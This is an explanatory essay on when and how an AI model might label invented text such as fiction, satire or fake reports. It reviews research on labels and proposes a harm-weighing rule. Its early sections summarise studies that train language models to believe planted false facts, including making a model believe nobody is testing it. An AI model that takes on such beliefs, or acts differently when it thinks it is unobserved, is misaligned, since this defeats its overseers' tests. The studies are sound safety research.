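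Sutradhar and Roger (2026) provide some evidence on how models treat false claims in the text they are given. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, they put invented facts in a marked field of the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. They wanted a model that would accept whatever the field contained, because safety testers sometimes need a model to believe, for instance, that nobody is testing it. By "belief" they mean only that the model behaves as if the fact were true, and their "belief rate" is the share of answers that act on the false fact without mentioning the prompt as its source.

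The original model, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had a belief rate of 0.09 on simple questions. It sometimes went along with a false fact, but when it did, it almost always said where the fact had come from. The researchers then trained it on documents that treated false facts as true, with each document's fact included in the prompt. On facts it had never seen, the belief rate rose to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and to 0.86 after 10,000. The researchers also used a method that translates the model's intermediate calculations into words. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up more when the prompt contained a false fact. In the trained model, a false fact in the prompt looked much like a true one.

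An assistant that answers "according to one website" keeps part of the text's original framing, and a user can check the website. Sutradhar and Roger's results suggest that models tend somewhat to name their sources without special training, and that training can remove this habit. In a second stage, they rewarded the model for using the fact without naming its source, and it also cited the prompt less often on other kinds of question. A developer who rewards smooth, confident answers might weaken the habit by accident, though they didn't test this. Their experiment also used a field in the prompt rather than web pages, and did not include truth labels.

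### Labelled falsehoods in training data

An assistant that misreads a page can give a better answer later if someone corrects the page. A false claim learned in training is harder to remove, because the model no longer needs the page to repeat it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether labels prevent such learning. They were studying how deeply a developer could implant a false belief, rather than fiction, and added labels to see whether a model would still learn the claims when told the documents were false.

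One of the false claims was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each claim, the researchers began with several paragraphs about a world in which it was true, with background and supporting reasons. A language model then invented documents from that world, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers further trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a finished chat model, on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Each invented document was about 500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).

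The study used 24 claims in four groups. "Egregious" claims contradicted basic knowledge, such as a law of gravity with the wrong exponent. "Subtle" claims were technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. The other two groups described false but conceivable events, one from before the model's original training data ended and the other from after.

Slocum and colleagues measured belief in several ways. They asked the model open questions about the claim, had it choose between the true and false answers, and showed it full accounts of a world where the claim was true and one where it was false, then asked which was more likely to be real. Less directly, they gave it tasks that depended on the claim, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also argued with the model over four turns, and trained simple classifiers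 on its internal activity to see whether it represented the claim as true. Another model judged the answers in most of these tests.

Training on unlabeled documents worked well for most false claims. The main exception was egregious claims, which models often abandoned under scrutiny. Telling a model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense lowered belief only slightly. Longer reasoning made almost no difference, and models switched positions while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The documents were all in English, but the models also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. A false claim can therefore spread to another language without anyone translating the source text, and it may lose its original label.

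The researchers then put a disclaimer at the top of every document. A general version stated that the document was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarized the invented world and identified the false parts. Both reduced belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones (the paper gives these results as charts, without exact rates). A more eye-catching label, calling the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", was no more effective.

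When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models found the disclaimer and identified the contents as false. During training, they either did not use this ability or used it and adopted the claims anyway. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, testing whether a model can understand a label does not show whether the label will stop a model trained on the text from adopting its claims.

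In one version, however, the researchers trained the model on chats instead of documents. Each chat began with an instruction that certain claims were false but that the model must pretend they were true. When the researchers removed the instruction for testing, the model no longer held the false beliefs, even the plausible ones. Neither the chat format nor the instruction to pretend was enough alone to prevent those beliefs.

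| What the training text carried | Effect in documents | Effect in chats |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that the content is false | Less belief in egregious claims, little or no change for plausible ones | Less belief in egregious claims, no change for plausible ones |
| An instruction to pretend that the content is true | No belief in egregious claims, and much less on some tests for the others | No belief in any group of claims |

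Slocum and colleagues suggest that a model playing a role can learn to produce false statements in that role without changing its answers outside it. This resembles the distinction between performative and sincere assertion, but it is a hypothesis about what happens inside the model. A simpler explanation is that the instruction contained the false facts, so the model could use them to produce the right replies without memorising as much. However, the longer disclaimer also contained a summary of the false facts and did not have this effect, so this can't be the full explanation.

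After a paper on "negation neglect", in which models learn claims that their training text denies, LessWrong member gabeorosan informally tested whether different wording would work better. Stating plainly that the document was false did little. Attributing the text to a known fiction author, or having an expert deny the claim, seemed to help considerably. But after another reader challenged this result, gabeorosan agreed that the improvement came largely from differences in phrasing, and that the model may just have learned to disbelieve one particular fact. Mentioning the subject of the false claim seemed to matter more than who denied it. This is weak evidence from a single claim, but it is a reason not to assume that "a novel by" will work where "this is false" failed.

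### What this means for labelled fiction

The four groups of claims correspond roughly to the requests in this reference. Labels worked best on egregious claims like the talking fox in request A, but that story is obviously fictional without one. They helped least with plausible, detailed claims, such as the Treaty of Rochester in request D and the reading trial in request F. The probability a model assigned to the false answer beforehand was a fairly good predictor of whether it would adopt the claim, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures. A label at the top is therefore least likely to protect a future model from the texts that most need one.

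But the claims in the experiment took up far more of the training text than a short story normally would. Models usually came to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents about it, and those documents made up half of the training text. A single alternate-history entry would be one page among billions. A text that many sites copy is more of a worry. Paraphrases of a single account worked about as well as varied documents when the researchers asked about the claim directly, but less well when the model had to reason from it. A widely reprinted hoax or joke might therefore teach a model to repeat a claim without affecting much else.

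There is also no general reason to keep fiction out of training data. Developers have used novels for years, and *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) examines what they contribute by comparing two versions of BERT, an early language model. Each was trained on 2 billion words, one on Wikipedia alone and the other on Wikipedia and a collection of books. The fiction helped mainly with the language of character, which an encyclopedia has little of. Models also describe Hogwarts as fictional, presumably because so many other pages discuss it as fiction, but no other pages do that for the bank report.

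Training on large numbers of false documents may also harm a model in ways beyond teaching it the false claim. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether 24 real and 24 fictional things were real. Models trained using Slocum and colleagues' method, on 10,000 documents about one false fact, became worse at telling the two apart. The model that had always seen the fact in its prompt kept most of this ability. Together with the result on pretence, this suggests that developers could train on invented text more safely if they kept it with the request that produced it. For example, a chat in which a novelist asks for a bank report and receives one is probably safer to train on than the same report scraped from a website. This is an inference, because neither experiment used ordinary requests for fiction.

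Even if the label in request D had no effect during training, it could still be useful beforehand. Models recognise a disclaimer when asked to look for one, so a developer could have a model read each document first, then discard those marked as invented or turn them into chats that begin with a request for fiction. This would miss copies that no longer carry the label, such as a sentence about the Treaty of Rochester on a history blog.

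## Deciding whether a request needs a label

A model deciding whether to add a label has little information beyond what the user has typed. The procedure below starts with what is evident in the request and leaves guesses about harm until later, so most requests for fiction are settled without them.

### The procedure

The first things to consider are the request's stated purpose and the setting, which suggests where the text will go next. In a chat window, users copy out what they need, so they will at least see a note outside the text. In a writing application, the text may go straight into a manuscript, where somebody would have to delete a line like "Here is your report". With automated publishing, a program posts the output, and perhaps nobody reads it first.

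A model can sometimes include a label even when a program accepts only a fixed format. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a developer wants some Python translated into JavaScript, with only valid code in the reply. The model doesn't know where the code will run. Instead of asking, it states its assumption in a code comment, which the computer ignores and a person can read. A label marking content as untrue could likewise go in a comment or a metadata field.

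The next step is to consider the form. If the text doesn't imitate a factual genre, such as a news report, an official notice or a study abstract, the model can write it without a label. That covers the fox story and most poems, plays and chapters of novels. The procedure also ends here for a counterfactual analysis, because it is the model's own claim and needs to be accurate. For the remaining requests, it matters how closely the text imitates the genre. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how much work AI-written misinformation makes for fact-checkers, rated articles from 1 to 5 on how well they passed for journalism, from obvious imposters to articles indistinguishable from real ones. The bank report would probably score near the top, while the pigeon's appointment would show readers that the text is satire.

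The next step is to check for real people, firms, places and dates. Huang and colleagues found that when models made up articles from scratch, they tended to combine real institutions, such as the Federal Reserve, with invented people. The bank report has a similar mix, so checking only for the names of real people would miss it. It also helps to check that invented names aren't already in use, since a plausible name for a bank may belong to a real one. A text without real names can still mislead if it makes a general claim about the world, as the study abstract does about a reading programme.

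The next questions are how hard the claim is to verify and what happens if people believe it. Even a claim that is easy to verify can do damage. A customer could check the bank report by ringing the bank, but a frightened customer may move the money first. The reading trial is harder to disprove, because failing to find a study doesn't show that nobody ran it, but few people would act rashly because of it. Checking also costs money, even when the text convinces nobody. Checking an article with Huang and colleagues' AI fact-checker cost about 18 US cents, roughly 12 times what the article cost to write. Their articles were deliberate misinformation, so a novelist's draft might be cheaper to check.

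In judging harm, Askell and colleagues consider how severe and reversible it would be, how many people it would affect, how vulnerable those people are, and whether the model's help makes any difference. Anyone can write four paragraphs about a bank, so declining to write them would do little to stop a hoaxer.

The last step is to choose a response:

- Clean text, if the form isn't factual or the likely harm is trivial. This should be by far the most common outcome.
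- A note outside the text, if the user may have overlooked something, such as the fact that the bank is real.
- A label inside the text, if the text looks factual, could do real harm and may well leave the conversation.
- A clarifying question, if the answer would change what the model writes. "Where will this appear?" can be useful, but "Is this a hoax?" is not, because a hoaxer will say no.
- A change that keeps the purpose, such as an invented name for the bank.
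- Refusal, if the harm would be serious and nothing milder would reduce it. An example is an evacuation order for a real town, in the real authority's format, that the user wants to send tonight.

Stating an assumption often works better than asking a question. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester. The model answers for Rochester, New York, and adds that the user may have meant a different Rochester. Similarly, the model could give the novelist a usable draft straight away by writing the bank report with an invented bank, saying that it has done so, and offering to change the name.

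Some evidence supports preferring this kind of change. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on innocent, ambiguous and malicious versions of 115 tasks. When a model answered an ambiguous request in general terms, without practical detail, its answer was still often unsafe. Answers were unsafe much less often when the model turned the request into a safer task and helped with that in full. Another AI model judged what was safe, and the study was more about dangerous assistance than fiction, although fraud and deception was one of its seven areas. But the bank report seems similar. A vaguer report would still name the bank and would be worse for the novel, whereas an invented bank lets the novelist keep every other detail.

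### When intent is ambiguous

A satirist, a teacher and a hoaxer may all use the same words to ask for a realistic report of a bank's failure. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people react to AI guardrails, pairs single queries with both an innocent and a malicious scenario. In its codebook, a request counts as ambiguous if it could reasonably be innocent or malicious, depending on context. For labelling, it is also possible that an innocent person requests the text and it reaches other people by accident.

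The usual advice is a sensible starting point. Under a grading rule in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), a model handles an ambiguous request properly if it helps with the innocent interpretation or asks what the user intends. Withholding help counts as over-refusal, and caveats are optional where the innocent interpretation is clearly safe. However, the innocent interpretation of the bank request isn't clearly safe, because the accidents come from innocent users.

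Askell and colleagues suggest imagining that 1,000 users sent the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. Their example is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most people who ask are probably curious or careful, and the information is easy to find, so the model can say what not to mix.

Suppose that 1,000 people ask for the bank report. (The numbers in the rest of this section are invented for illustration.) For 970 of them, the report stays in the novel, lesson or sketch it was written for. Another 20 also mean no harm, but their reports circulate by accident. The remaining 10 want to deceive people. For the 970, a label inside the text is a burden that protects nobody. It helps with the 20, but most of the 10 delete it.

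The model can't label only the reports that will cause trouble, though that would be better, because it can't identify them. A user who will cause an accident doesn't know it yet, and hoaxers can lie about what they intend. Suppose 10 of 1,000 users are hoaxers, or 1%. If 600 of the 990 honest users explain what the report is for, and 5 of the hoaxers make up an explanation, then hoaxers are 0.8% of the users who give a purpose (5 of 605) and 1.3% of those who don't (5 of 395). Both figures are close to 1%, so in this example a stated purpose barely helps the model identify hoaxers.

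A suspicious detail can be more informative. If 6 of the 10 hoaxers and 50 of the honest users want a particular agency's exact layout and today's date, the chance that such a user is a hoaxer rises to 6 in 56, or about 11%. That justifies more care, even though nearly nine in ten of these users are honest.

Askell and colleagues accept that a model usually can't verify what people say about themselves, but they still want it to consider stated purposes, partly because a user who lies to get help takes on some of the responsibility for what follows. That shift in responsibility is fair to the model's developer, but it doesn't help the bank's customers, so it shouldn't lower the estimate of harm. Askell and colleagues also let a model decline a task that would be harmful enough if the user's story were false, even if this user is telling the truth.

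Models also judge intent inconsistently. Uppaal and colleagues found that small changes in wording could change whether a model's answer to an ambiguous request was safe, so two novelists with the same need might get different treatment. This is a good reason to base a labelling policy mainly on the form of the text, the real names in it and the possible harm, which a model can assess without having to believe the user.

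Refusing everyone wouldn't reliably stop the hoaxers either. When Huang and colleagues plainly asked models to make up a misleading article, the models refused about two-thirds of the time, but with the most effective of the study's seven methods, they refused less than 1% of the time. A determined hoaxer can look for such a method, while a novelist is likely to ask plainly and be refused.

Rough numbers make the options easier to compare. Suppose the bother of deleting a headline tag counts as 1 unit of harm, and each report that gets out has a 40% chance of convincing its readers. A report that convinces them does 1,000 units of harm, so each report that gets out does 400 units on average. The table assumes that all 1,000 users get the same response, and it counts harm to users only for the 990 honest ones.

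| Response (invented figures) | Reports made harmless, out of 30 | Harm avoided | Cost to honest users | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Note outside the text | 2 | 800 | 198 | +602 |
| Label inside the text | 9 | 3,600 | 990 | +2,610 |
| Invented bank | 18 | 7,200 | 1,980 | +5,220 |
| Refusal | 30 | 12,000 | 19,800 | −7,800 |

Of the label's 9 successes, 8 are accidents prevented and one is a hoax that fails because the hoaxer forgets to delete the label. Using an invented bank prevents most of the accidents but none of the hoaxes, since a hoaxer can easily put the real name back. The figure for refusal is on the high side because it is based on the assumption that hoaxers give up when refused.

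That assumption becomes important when the stakes are higher. If the harm were ten times greater, refusing would have a higher balance than using the invented bank, 100,200 to 70,020. But if the ten hoaxers wrote the four paragraphs themselves, refusing would prevent only the accidents, and its balance would fall to 60,200. Askell and colleagues think some tasks are so dangerous that a model should decline them even if only one user in a million would misuse them. That policy makes the most sense when the misuser needs the model's help, which a bank hoaxer doesn't.

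### A simple rule

The same reasoning gives a rule for a single request. Add a label inside the text when

P × B × H × r > C

where P is the chance that the text reaches later readers without its frame, B is the chance that they believe it, H is the harm if they do, r is the share of that harm the label prevents, and C is the label's cost to the user. H and C have to be in the same units. In the example of 1,000 users, r is 9/30, or 0.3. The next section looks at evidence for what r might really be.

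For request C, we set P at 0.05, a little above the 0.03 for the 1,000 users, because the novelist shares drafts with a writing group. This gives 0.05 × 0.4 × 1,000 × 0.3 = 6, which is greater than the label's downside of 1, so the model should add the label.

For the fox in request A, P is still 0.05 and r is still 0.3, but B is 0.001 and H is 1. The result is 0.000015, which is far below any realistic drawback of adding a label. Because the rule multiplies its inputs, even a very popular fox story needs no label if nobody believes it.

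People make satire to share it, so P for request B might be 0.2. If B is 0.3 for the commuter statistics and H is 5, the result is 0.2 × 0.3 × 5 × 0.3 = 0.09. The loss from a label that spoils the joke might be 3, so the harm would have to be more than 30 times greater to justify a label.

The model can also use the rule to compare responses if each has its own r and C. For request C, an invented bank with r = 0.6 and C = 2 gives 12 − 2 = 10, while the label gives 6 − 1 = 5, so the model should try the invented bank first.

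These results are less certain than they look. If three of the inputs for request C are lowered, to P = 0.02, B = 0.2 and r = 0.2, the result falls to 0.8 and the label is no longer worth adding. Nobody could say with confidence that the original numbers were better. If all four inputs were three times too high, the true result would be 6/81, or about 0.07, and if they were all three times too low, it would be 486. Independent errors of that size would partly cancel out, but the result would still typically be off by a factor of about nine, which is enough to change the decision.

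H is probably the hardest to estimate, because a rare event can account for so much of it. Suppose that of every 50 escaped reports that people believe, 49 do 100 units of harm each and one starts a run on the bank that does 45,000. The average is 998, about the same as the 1,000 in the example. Without the run, H is 100 and the result is 0.6, so the model should leave the label off. The case for labelling the bank report therefore depends on how likely a run is, and nobody has good data on how often novelists' drafts cause one.

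For these reasons, a model shouldn't do this calculation for every request. The rule is more useful to the person writing the policy, who can try a range of inputs for each kind of text. If every plausible set of inputs gives the same answer, that answer can become a firm default. If the answer varies, a simple measure such as using an invented name is probably best, because a mistake does little harm either way.

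### The six requests

(A) The fox story needs no label, because nobody is likely to take it for fact.

(B) The pigeon item should also be unlabeled, with commuter statistics as absurd as the appointment. If the user wants believable figures, the model can mention outside the text that readers may quote them. The possible harm is too small to justify more than that.

The model should use an invented bank in the bank report and tell the novelist that it has. If the novel needs the real bank, the model should put a label inside the report by default, because the expected harm from an unlabeled report probably outweighs the small inconvenience to the novelist.

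(D) The encyclopedia entry about the Armada is a closer decision. With P at 0.1, B at 0.3, H at 10 and r at 0.3, the expected benefit of a label is 0.09, the same as for the satire. But a label doesn't spoil alternate history the way it spoils a joke, because readers of alternate history like to know that they are reading it. If putting "alternate history" in the title reduces the entry's value by 0.05, the label is just about worth including when the entry stands alone. An entry inside a novel or game doesn't need the label if the surrounding work already makes clear that the entry is alternate history.

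(E) The analysis of a Gore presidency should have no truth label, because the model is sincerely claiming that certain things would have followed. The model should instead say how confident it is. OpenAI's 2025 text lists historical counterfactuals among the questions without a definitive answer, for which a model should express uncertainty. The model should also keep "would have" in each paragraph that someone might quote on its own.

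Labelling the teacher's abstract as invented would defeat the exercise, but a footer reading "Classroom exercise" would let later readers see where the page came from without revealing to pupils what is wrong with the study. The answer sheet can say that nobody ran the trial. The model should also avoid naming real journals and researchers, which the exercise doesn't need.

### When the user wants the label removed

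Suppose the novelist insists on using the real bank, gets a report with "FICTIONAL" in the headline and asks for a clean copy. The request is weak evidence of a hoax, because a hoaxer has little reason to ask when deleting the word is quicker. If 300 of the 990 honest users ask and 3 of the 10 hoaxers do, the chance that someone who asks is a hoaxer is still about 1%.

A request to remove the label does change r, because a user who wants it gone will probably delete it anyway. Keeping it therefore prevents almost no harm, and the model should normally remove it, after mentioning the risk once if it hasn't already. Askell and colleagues similarly let users turn off the disclaimer on a persuasive essay by saying they know it is one-sided. That disclaimer is there for the user, though, whereas the reason to remove a truth label is that insisting on it would achieve very little.

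A label would be more useful if the text were going straight to a publishing program, because nobody would delete the label by hand. In that case, the model should find out where the text will appear before removing the label.

The model should also consider the user's other requests. Someone might ask for a fictional news report, then ask the model to add a real bank's name, today's date and a news agency's layout, and finally to remove the label. Each request is ordinary, but together they produce something that could pass as real news. Askell and colleagues warn that users may split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. If the whole conversation suggests a hoax, the model should decline to finish the report, because a hoaxer would delete any label the model insisted on.

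### Long role-play

In a role-play that lasts for hours, a label on every reply would be tedious and unnecessary, because the user set up the game and knows it is fiction. Askell and colleagues let users tell the model not to break character to say that it is an AI, although it must still do so when needed to avoid harm. The model usually doesn't need to keep labeling its replies as untrue if it and the user established the fiction at the start.

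The model should repeat the procedure whenever the game produces a document that could be shared outside it. In a newsroom game, for example, a user playing the editor might ask the model's character for a finished story about a real bank's collapse. That story could be shared as easily as the novelist's report, so the model should treat it the same way. Inventing a bank works especially well here because it doesn't interrupt the game.

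The model should also step out of the fiction if the user sincerely asks whether something in it is true. "Has the bank really failed?" may be a line of dialogue, but if the user then mentions having an account there, the model should answer in its own voice.

In a long game, the model can also lose track of the fact that it is playing one. OpenAI's 2025 text notes that when a ChatGPT conversation becomes too long for the model to process in full, the system cuts part of it. If the system cuts the opening message, the model, much like a later reader, sees pages of confident statements and nothing to show that they began as a game. An application built for role-play should therefore keep a short description of the game where the model will always see it.

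### When an agent publishes the text itself

If an AI agent posts the bank report itself, a note outside the text is useless because it stays in a log, where the strangers reading the report won't see it. P also rises sharply. With P at 0.8 and the other inputs for request C unchanged, the result is 96, so even large errors in the inputs are unlikely to change the decision. The agent should use an invented bank or put a label inside the post. If the user's instructions rule out both, it should leave the post as a draft and ask the user.

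OpenAI's 2025 guidance doesn't clearly require the agent to ask before posting. It says that a model needn't pause for approval of a step that the user's request logically requires, and a request for a post requires posting. But it also tells the model to weigh the inconvenience of a question against the harm of a wrong assumption, and an alarming post about a real bank may be impossible to take back. When the agent does ask, it should say what it will post, on which account and who will see it. If it only asks for permission to continue, the user won't learn from the question that the post could pass for news.

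An agent shouldn't avoid deciding whether a report needs a label by passing it unlabelled to another program for posting. According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec has a new note that a model should not get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly.

Asking about each post would be tiresome for an account that publishes satire every day. The agent can check once that the account's name or profile makes the satire clear, then ask only about posts that could do serious harm if they circulated without that context.

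Sometimes a model invents a report that nobody asked for. A developer might tell an agent to fill a new website with sample articles, and the agent might write one about a real bank to make it look realistic. Askell and colleagues hold a model to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what it does on instruction. The agent has no reason to use a real bank here, so it should invent a bank instead.

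## Wording and placing a label so that readers use it

The rule in the previous section needs a value for r, the share of the harm that a label prevents, and the 0.3 used there was a guess. r depends on how often the label is still attached when a later reader sees the text, and on how much it changes what that reader believes. Psychologists have studied the effect on belief for decades, first with stories and films and more recently with AI-made headlines and videos. Labels work less well than one might hope, but some wordings work much better than others.

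### Labels on stories, films and satire

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, found little sign that telling readers a story is fiction reduces its effect on their beliefs. They gave 97 undergraduates a nine-page account of a psychiatric patient stabbing a young girl to death in a shopping mall. A bold notice at the top told some students it was a short story from an Ohio fiction magazine and told others it was a report from an Ohio newspaper, with a layout to match. The students then answered questions such as how often stabbings happen at Ohio malls and whether psychiatric patients should go out unsupervised. The notice made no significant difference to their answers or to how absorbed they were in the story.

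This result weakens the case for labels less than it seems to. With only about 50 students reading each version, Green and Brock could easily have missed a modest effect. They also analysed beliefs about the wider world, and a reader can know that a murder is invented while still thinking the story is realistic about malls. Similarly, a customer who reads the label on the bank report might accept that this bank is safe but keep a vague impression that banks are fragile. Novels often leave impressions like that, and a labelling policy needn't try to prevent them.

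However, when asked whether the story was fiction, 32 of the 95 students whose answers counted gave the wrong answer or didn't know, although they had seen the notice in the same session. Someone who retells the bank report the next day may remember the failure and forget the label.

A fiction label may also make readers slightly less critical. In *Fact versus fiction labeling* (2006), Green, Garst and colleagues had 392 students read a speech presented as either a real event or a dramatic creation. Students seemed to examine the "fact" version more critically, but both versions persuaded them equally.

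The invented Treaty of Rochester in request D is a specific false fact, and readers pick those up from fiction too. In *Learning errors from fiction*, Marsh and Fazio (2006) gave students stories with factual errors in them and then tested their knowledge. The students' reliance on the stories did not fall when they were warned beforehand about errors in fiction, or when the stories were easier, which should have left them more attention for spotting mistakes. Asking them to check for errors after every sentence helped, but few people will read a screenshot that carefully, and readers still repeated about 5% of the errors they had noticed, according to Dreyer's (2013) summary of the work.

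Warnings work much better when they identify the error. In *Using popular films to enhance classroom learning* (Butler, Zaromb and colleagues, 2009), students studied accurate history texts and watched film clips that partly contradicted them. Before each clip, the students received a general warning, a specific warning or none, and a week later they took a test on the texts. According to Education Week (2009), the study had 54 participants, all undergraduates, and the specific warnings gave both the film's version of an event and what really happened.

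When a historical film contradicted a text, students recalled the film's version up to 50% of the time, according to WashU's *Historical movies help students learn*. They also misremembered the false information as coming from the text, according to The Psychologist. General warnings were about as useful as no warning, according to Live Science's *Students Recall More Hollywood than History*. The specific warning substantially reduced the effect, according to the paper's abstract. In a less cautious summary for the university, Butler said it "completely negated" the effect.

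Asking people to look for errors themselves is a poor substitute for a specific warning. In *Mnemonic effects of monitoring misinformation* (Umanath, Butler and Marsh, 2012), viewers who were told to watch for inaccuracies in historical films took in just as much misinformation as the others. *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors* (Eslick, Fazio and Marsh, 2011) found that pointing readers towards the errors could backfire. A specific warning probably helps because it supplies the right answer.

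The most useful explanation for satire is often that the piece is a joke. Garrett, Bond and Poulsen (2019) concede in *Maybe you know that article is satire* that labelling satire may seem to spoil it, but they call labelling the most effective way they know to stop people taking it as fact. In an experiment by Garrett and Poulsen, flags based on a publisher's own description of itself as humour worked better than warnings from fact-checkers or from other users. Garrett suspects this is partly because the humour flags explained why the statement was false. The label "satire" accounts for the whole article, so readers aren't left wondering who got it wrong, as they are with a bare "false".

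### What readers infer from "made by AI"

Readers often treat a label about a text's origin as a sign of whether the text is true. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed about 2,000 Americans 16 headlines each, half of them true. Some participants rated the headlines' accuracy, and the others rated their own willingness to share them. Labeling headlines as AI-generated lowered these ratings by 2.66 percentage points, while labeling false headlines as false lowered them by 9.33 points. The AI label had a similar effect on true and false headlines, and on headlines that people had written.

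A second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, helps explain this. Some participants first read a definition of "AI-generated". When the term was defined to mean that AI had only polished a journalist's article or written a first draft, the label had no significant effect. When it was defined to mean that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, the label lowered ratings about as much as it did with no definition. People seem to assume that nobody supervised the AI, and they distrust the result somewhat.

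Labelling the bank report as AI-written would therefore probably make customers slightly more sceptical of it. But the same label would also make them more sceptical of an accurate AI-written summary of the bank's quarterly results, so a label saying whether the text is true is better if one is available.

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared more wordings in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. The researchers measured changes in belief in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary, in which 0.2 conventionally counts as small. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. The gap between "AI-generated" and "False" could have been due to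 chance, but the gap with "Manipulated" probably wasn't.

In the second experiment, a label disclosing the use of AI and warning that the image "could mislead people" lowered belief by 0.34. The disclosure and the warning did not strengthen each other's effect, but the combination was the most effective label tested. Labels that only disclosed the use of AI had little effect on people's stated willingness to share or like a post. The experiments tested images rather than text, and all the images were misleading, so the results can't show how much the labels would hurt an accurate post.

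Other studies found different results. In the two experiments of *It Works When It Works*, AI labels on political images changed people's views of how the image was made but not of whether it was true. The Debrief describes an experiment with more than 400 people in which an AI label made false science posts more credible and correct ones less so. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* raises the concern that people confuse the authenticity of an image with the truth of the information beside it, so labelling the image can reduce belief in true information. These studies used different material and questions, which may explain some of the disagreement. It would still be unwise to rely on a label of origin to make readers' beliefs more accurate.

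Labels that show where a text came from seem to matter less for arguments than for headlines. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly 95% of those told that AI had written the message believed the label, but the group's support shifted almost exactly as much as that of people who saw no label. However, the researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages, and the label credited an "expert AI model", so readers had little reason to discount what they read. A less flattering label on a less accurate text might have had more effect.

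### When people believe the warning and still use the content

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested how people respond to a video they know is fake. In their second experiment, 275 Americans watched a one-minute video in which a fictional official seemed to admit taking a bribe. Some saw a deepfake, a video altered with AI, and others saw a real recording of an actor or a control version with the admission obscured. Of those who saw the deepfake without a warning, 86.5% judged the official guilty based on the video. A general warning that deepfakes exist reduced this to 62.5%, and a specific warning that this video was one reduced it to 47.1%.

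In the third experiment, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat, and the specific warning reduced the share from 87.5% to 56%. Across the three experiments, about half of the participants who accepted that the video was a deepfake still relied on what it showed.

The general warning also made people who had watched the real video less sure of Carter's guilt, even though it did not make them significantly more likely to think the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding such warnings because they may spread distrust of genuine footage.

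The set-up may explain some of this. Carter was fictional, so viewers may have judged him as they would a film character, whose crimes count within the story. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge this possibility. The groups were also small. In the second experiment, only 34 people saw the deepfake with a specific warning.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with 1,250 people in Britain. In the deepfake, a supposed witness accused a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. The warning told viewers that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was therefore likely to be false. It considerably reduced how guilty they thought the politician was, but they still thought him guiltier than people who had seen no video did. The researchers expected an Indian accent to make the witness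 less credible to British viewers, but it made her more credible.

These results allow a rough check on r. Clark and Lewandowsky's specific warning cut reliance on the deepfake by about 46% in one experiment and 36% in the other. If a label inside the bank report worked as well, r would be about 0.4 with the label on every copy and 0.3 with it on three-quarters of them. Three-quarters is probably optimistic, because people can easily crop screenshots. But a bank customer may take more notice of a label than Clark and Lewandowsky's viewers did, because the bank is real and the customer can ring it.

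Deciding on request C doesn't require a precise value of r. With the other inputs from the previous section, a label on the bank report is worth adding if r is above 0.05. For the Armada entry in request D, r must be above about 0.17, so a vague or easily lost label may not be worth adding.

### What happens to text without a label

Labelling some false items can make people more inclined to believe the unlabelled ones. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) found that when some false headlines carried warnings, people rated false headlines without warnings as more accurate. According to Engineers Ireland's *The catch to putting warning labels on fake news*, 6,739 Americans took part in the two experiments, and adding "Verified" tags to the true stories removed the effect. 1Cademy's notes on the first experiment, *The implied truth effect*, put the increase in belief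 at almost a third of the decrease that the warnings produced. If those proportions held elsewhere, labelling one false story in four would leave total belief in the false stories roughly unchanged, because the three unlabelled stories would each gain about a third of what the labelled one lost.

Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect of this kind. Their result contradicts the earlier one less than it may appear to, because most of their labels marked headlines as AI-generated, and the absence of such a label doesn't make a headline more likely to be true. Where they did label headlines as false, they labelled all the false ones, so there were no unlabelled false headlines for people to trust more.

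The effect probably matters most where labelled and unlabelled texts appear together. If a worksheet contains three invented study abstracts but labels only one, pupils may well conclude that the other two are real. The same could happen on a website that tags half of its satire. It is better to label the whole collection once, in a masthead or page footer, or to label every item. A stranger who sees the bank screenshot in a group chat is unlikely to infer much from a missing label, because they know nothing about the model's labelling policy.

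Adding "Verified" tags is not an option for most models, because a model usually hasn't checked the text it would be vouching for.

### Choosing the wording and the place

The table compares the main options. The experiments above are mostly about wording, so the entries on copying and drawbacks are largely judgments about how people read and share texts.

| Choice | What survives copying | Cost to the work | How it fails |
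|---|---|---|---|
| General wording, such as "may contain errors" | Depends on its position | Slight, because it gives nothing away | Readers don't learn which claims are false |
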